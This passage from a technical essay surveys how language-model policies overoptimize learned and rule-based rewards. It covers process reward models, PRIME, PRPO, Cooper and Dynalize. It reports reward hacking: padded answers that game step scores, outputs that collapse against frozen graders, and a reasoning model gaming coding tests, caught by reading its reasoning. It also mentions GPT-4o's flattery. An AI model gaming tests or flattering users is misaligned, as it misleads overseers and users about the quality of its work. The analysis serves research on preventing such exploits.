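Stiennon and colleagues provide some evidence for this. After the earlier problem with copying, OpenAI trained its labellers, discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. On a set of comparisons that the team checked, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). People preferred the summaries from policies trained on these labels to the human-written ones, and the researchers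 checked that the policies weren't simply copying. But OpenAI had also switched to larger models and to labelling in batches, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better labels.

Asking more people is a weaker remedy. When the team took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A majority vote removes careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three labellers share, such as trusting a confident tone.

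Better information helps people catch errors that are easy to check. A worker who has to open every link will stop rewarding broken ones. In the study of misleading models, checking answers against a key exposed the false positives immediately, and a developer who has such a key can reward correct answers automatically instead of asking for opinions. Ziegler and colleagues also suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of asking which summary is better, since people may agree that a problem exists even when they would rank the summaries differently.

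People also judged GPT-4o more accurately after using it for longer. Their first reactions were favourable, but after a few days of public use the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw that version. The better judgements of expert testers before the release and of the public after it had no influence on the reward. One case doesn't show that delayed ratings would make a good training signal, and the policy might have changed by the time they arrived.

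Stiennon and colleagues proposed training AI systems to help people judge tasks that are too hard for them to judge alone, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also calls for research on assisting evaluators. Leaving the judgement entirely to an AI system is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the labels may then inherit that system's biases. None of the four laboratory projects tested whether assistance helps judges notice what they would otherwise miss.

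Adding labels from better judges doesn't remove the errors in the old labels. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained new reward models on old and new comparisons together, because old labels are expensive to replace and help cover ordinary answers. Suppose that three quarters of the labels come from people who overrate flattery by half a point, and the rest from people who don't. A reward model fitted to all the labels will still overrate flattery by about 0.37 points. To remove the error, the developer has to relabel the old comparisons or give them less weight, but giving them less weight makes the reward model's estimates less certain for everything else those comparisons covered.

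## Language-model rewards corrected by outcomes or updated during training

Some tasks can be scored without a human judge. A maths problem has a known answer, and a text adventure game records whether the player reached the goal. On tasks like these, a language model can learn from true outcomes, as AlphaZero does, and researchers have built evaluators for language models that work much like AlphaZero's value network.

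### Predicting success from an unfinished answer

A process reward model scores each step of an answer rather than the answer as a whole. Some learn from human labels that mark each step as right or wrong. Others predict whether the final answer will be correct, as AlphaZero's value network predicts the result of an unfinished game.

To make a training target, a developer cuts an answer off after some step, lets the policy finish it several times, and checks the final answers. If 6 of 8 completions reach the correct answer, the target for that step is 0.75. If the next step contains an algebra mistake and only 2 of 8 completions recover from it, the target for that step is 0.25. These targets are rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 for eight completions.

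*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this soft estimation. Hard estimation sets the target at 1 if any completion is correct, so both steps in the example would get 1, which overestimates the expected result. Yuan and colleagues also say that soft targets are too low on difficult problems, where the policy rarely finds the answer even from a good step. This criticism is fair if developers want the target to show whether the step is sound, but a low target is correct as a forecast of this policy's own results.

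The targets also take a lot of computation to produce. With eight completions per step, a ten-step answer requires 80 extra completions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting data this way takes about 39 times as much computation as training a model that scores only whole answers. AlphaZero's labels take less computation because one finished game labels every position in it.

### Why adding up step scores can go wrong

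AlphaZero uses its value estimates to compare moves. If training instead rewarded the program with the sum of its estimates over a whole game, it could score highly by reaching a winning position and then delaying checkmate as long as possible.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that a process reward model gives to each step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that adding up imperfect step scores amplifies their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores. For example, an answer with three sound steps, each scored 0.8, would total 2.4. Adding five needless restatements, each scored 0.7, would raise the total to 5.9.

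A method called PURE avoids this by using the lowest score in the answer, as Ding, Lv and colleagues explain in *PRPO* (2026). The short answer then gets 0.8 and the padded one 0.7. Yuan and colleagues instead reward the change in predicted success from one step to the next, so a step that lowers the prediction from 0.75 to 0.25 gets a reward of −0.5. Over a whole answer, the changes add up to the last prediction minus the first, so padding increases the total reward only if it raises the last prediction. Neither method helps if the model overrates the answer as a whole.

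### A frozen predictor in a text game

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested a method called AgentPRM in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, a policy with 3 billion parameters plays many games, and the target for each action is the average result of the attempts that took that action in the same situation. A process reward model learns to predict these targets, then stays frozen while the policy trains to choose actions that the reward model scores highly.

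One run used a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts. The policy's success rate rose to 82%, but after 400 training steps it began to fall and eventually reached 70%. The process reward on held-out data rose throughout. Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising too, so they did not reveal the decline.

This is overoptimization without any labelling mistakes, because the game determined whether each attempt succeeded. The process reward model was trained on true outcomes, but none from the changed policy, as in the tandem experiments on Atari games.

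Too little data may have contributed to success falling while reward rose. Choudhury planned to compare 10,000 attempts with 70,000, but reports this result only for 10,000. A related experiment suggests that more data would have helped. With 10,000 attempts, the success rate of a policy first trained to imitate a reference player fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. When half of each target came from a value estimate fitted to 70,000 of the reference player's own attempts, success rose steadily to 82%. The reference player's results were useful even though it succeeded only about 65% of the time.

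Retraining the process reward model between rounds let the policy keep improving:

| Policy | Success rate | Success rate choosing the best of 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round one | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round two | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round three | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The second column shows results when the process reward model picks among 16 candidate actions at every turn. In each round, success rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the process reward model beyond its training data. Success rose again after the process reward model was retrained with attempts from the new policy. The last round added only 2.3 percentage points, or three of the 134 test games.

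Choudhury did not train a comparison policy against the first process reward model for all three rounds, so it is unclear from the table how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model. The paper also gives the number of attempts per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another, so it is unclear how much data each round used. Each round continued training the previous round's policy, an approach that had worked badly in Wolf and colleagues' experiment with a simulated judge. One likely reason it worked here is that Choudhury ended each round when success levelled off, before the policy had gone far wrong.

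### Updating the process reward model with every batch

Sampling eight completions from every step is too slow to repeat throughout training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that updates a process reward model during policy training using only the results of finished answers.

PRIME builds on a result from Yuan and colleagues' earlier work. The reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for each token is

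r = β log[ φ(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far) ]

where φ is the reward model's probability for the token and π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting policy. With β at 0.05, a token that the reward model considers twice as likely as the starting policy does earns 0.035. The rewards for all the tokens add up to a score for the whole answer, and training raises that total for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. Nobody has to label the steps.

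Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total at any point in the answer equals

q = β log E[ exp(R/β) ]

where R is the reward model's score for a finished answer and the average runs over the ways in which the starting model might finish this one. A large β brings q close to the ordinary average of R, as in soft estimation, and a small β brings it close to the highest R, as in hard estimation. The running total is therefore a kind of value estimate. It differs from AlphaZero's in two ways. It forecasts the reward model's own score for the finished answer, which is correct only as far as training has fitted that score to true results, and it assumes that the starting model, not the current policy, will finish the answer.

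In each PRIME training step, the policy generates several answers to each problem and a rule checks them. PRIME then uses the results to update both the process reward model and the policy. Policy training already requires these checked answers, so correcting the process reward model requires no extra samples.

Cui and colleagues compared a process reward model updated during training with a frozen one and concluded that the updates were key to PRIME's success. They also found that initializing the reward model from a copy of the starting policy worked better than using a process reward model trained in advance. This is direct evidence that training on true outcomes from the current policy improves a learned evaluator for text.

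In PRIME's main comparison, a policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 28.8% on seven maths and coding benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with rewards for checked answers alone. The 4.1-point gap shows that scores for individual tokens can help, but it doesn't measure the effect of updating them.

PRIME also includes the checked result in the policy's reward, along with the token scores. A wrong answer therefore lowers the policy's reward even when the process reward model scores it highly. AlphaZero's policy gets no direct reward for the game's result.

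### Adding outcomes to a frozen model's scores

PRPO also combines process scores with checked results, but leaves the process reward model frozen. Ding and colleagues used a publicly available 7-billion-parameter reward model and first trained a policy on its scores alone. The policy's answers became shorter until they were meaningless strings.

They suggest that low scores early in an answer caused the collapse. Training makes a poorly scored opening less likely, and a good later step can't make up for this because the policy has to write the opening to reach it. By this argument, even perfectly accurate scores would be unsafe if used this way. The collapse may therefore have come from how training used the scores, so it isn't clear evidence that the policy found errors in them.

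PRPO adds the answer's result to the score of each part:

A = (s − 0.5)/0.289 + (R − R̄)

Here s is the process score for one part of the answer, between 0 and 1. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution over that range. R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R̄ is the average of R over eight answers to the same problem. Training makes the tokens in that part more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

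If half of the answers are correct, a part that scores 0.8 gets 1.04 + 0.5 = 1.54 in a correct answer and 1.04 − 0.5 = 0.54 in a wrong one. Because 0.54 is positive, training still encourages that part in a wrong answer, though less strongly. The outcome doesn't always override the process score, so training can keep encouraging a part that the frozen model overrates by enough.

Policies trained on results alone solved 61.2% of 500 maths problems with 1.5 billion parameters and 69.8% with 7 billion. PRPO raised these scores to 64.4% and 72.0%. PURE reached 64.2% and 71.4%, only one problem fewer than PRPO for the smaller policy and three fewer for the larger.

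The method was also sensitive to where it divided the answers. PRPO normally splits them at points where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. The smaller policy scored about 50% before reinforcement learning, but its accuracy fell to 29.8% when Ding and colleagues split the answers into equal parts instead, and to 2.4% when they split them at random. The reward in these runs still included the checked results, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

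### Rewarding only the checked answer

Developers can also base the reward only on the result of the check, without a learned evaluator, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Cui and colleagues' version, a maths answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes. If 2 of 8 answers to a maths problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers get 0.75 more than average and the wrong ones 0.25 less. Training then makes the correct answers more likely.

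Without a reward model, there is none to exploit or keep up to date. The disadvantage is that each answer gets a single reward, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sound derivation, and the reward doesn't directly indicate which steps were good.

Cui and colleagues give three reasons why process reward models are hard to use on a large scale. First, a correct step is hard to define, since even a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. Second, labelling steps from the latest policy throughout training is too expensive, but a reward model that is never updated can be exploited. Third, training a separate reward model adds to the cost. They say DeepSeek's team reached similar conclusions and therefore didn't use process reward models in its large-scale training. DeepSeek instead used checked answers to train DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model.

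Outcome checkers can still be exploited, although Cui and colleagues describe one kind, exact matching against a known answer, as "unhackable". A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, for instance by handling only the cases that the tests cover. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model had gamed its coding tasks, which they discovered by having another language model read its reasoning. Maths checkers make mistakes too. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used one called Math-Verify and found that it accepted 15 of 549 wrong answers. A policy could learn to write more answers of the kind it wrongly accepts. A passed test is a true outcome only if passing it means that the task is done, as winning does in chess, where the program can only make legal moves and checkmate is the goal itself.

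### Training a grader alongside the policy

Math-Verify's more common error was rejecting correct answers. It accepted only 345 of 549 (63%), mostly because it couldn't extract answers written in an unexpected format. A policy trained on its scores gets no reward for many correct solutions.

A learned grader is more flexible than a rule-based one such as Math-Verify. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model that takes the problem, the known answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct. On one benchmark, it agreed with the correct labels 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. They then trained some policies on Math-Verify's output, some on the frozen reward model's scores, and some with Cooper, which keeps updating the reward model during policy training.

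For each update, Cooper takes a response from the current policy that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model rewrites the response to end in a wrong answer, and training widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two versions. This uses Math-Verify where it is most reliable, since 96% of the responses it accepted in the test were correct.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for policies that started from two small open models:

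| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated by Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are averages of the scores on the individual benchmarks. The paper prints 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, which doesn't match its five scores.)

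With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed after about 120 training steps, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Both runs used the same policy, initial reward model and problems, so the comparison is close to a clean test of correcting the reward model during training.

The experiment doesn't establish why Cooper works. The wrong answers in its updates come from the assistant model, not from the policy's own attempts to exploit the reward model, so Cooper never directly marks an exploit as wrong. It may work by reinforcing the reward model's reliance on the final answer over the rest of the response, or exploits may stop working because the reward model keeps changing. Making the same updates with responses from the starting model instead of the current policy could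 distinguish these explanations, but Hong and colleagues don't report such a run.

Cooper also beat Math-Verify by only about half a point for each model. Updating the reward model therefore avoided the severe failure that the frozen one had caused, but a developer with a good checker could have used it alone and done almost as well.

The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout Cooper's training. The frozen version had nearly the same accuracy but failed completely as a training signal. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor measure of whether a policy can exploit a reward model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the related argument that researchers should evaluate process reward models by their effect on the policies trained with them.

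### Penalties written during training

Counselling and fiction have no answer key. For such tasks, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present Dynalize, which leaves the preference reward model as it is but changes the total reward during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty to a list each time. A smaller language model then checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

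reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

For example, a response that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties gets 0.4, less than a response that scores 0.9 and triggers none. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it, and it can be added again if the habit returns. In creative writing, the penalty for excessive length had to be added again 20 steps after it first appeared.

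Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sword Health, trained a policy with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, it replied to patients in counselling conversations, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, it wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. For the gold score, they used public benchmarks in which a language model grades the conversations from 1 to 6 and the stories from 0 to 100:

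| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Dynalize ended with a lower score from the reward model, but its final benchmark scores were higher than the best ones reached without it, so stopping the ordinary training early would not have matched those scores.

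Without penalties, the counselling policy came to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost every story by the writing policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A labeller comparing two responses would have little reason to object to either word, since neither is a flaw in a single response. The repetition shows only across many responses, which is how Dynalize looks for it.

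The counselling benchmark may favour Dynalize somewhat. Dynalize's instructions to the model that writes the penalties mention formulaic openings and templated structure as typical bad habits, and one of the benchmark's five criteria rates replies on much the same things. Dynalize's late checkpoints scored 0.37 points higher on that criterion than the best checkpoint from ordinary training, but only about 0.10 higher on average on the other four.

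The same language model also wrote the penalties and graded the results. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the counselling conversations, Dynalize kept its lead. All three graders are language models, though, and might make the same mistakes, as human labellers often do. No psychologists rated the final policies.

### Retraining on the habits that Dynalize found

Baldo and colleagues also used Dynalize's list of bad habits to test whether retraining the reward model would fix them. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counselling policy's responses. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it.

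The policy exploited the new reward model too. The policy's benchmark score rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising. The bad habits that Dynalize found were mostly different from the earlier ones. The new comparisons may well have fixed the old errors without removing others, much as training KataGo against known attacks left it vulnerable to new ones. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

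The test covers only one round of retraining, and people didn't label the new comparisons. The old reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so the new comparisons could repeat any of its errors that Dynalize had missed. The new reward model also stayed frozen while the policy trained against it. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so this accuracy again couldn't be used to predict how reliable either would remain as a policy trained against it.
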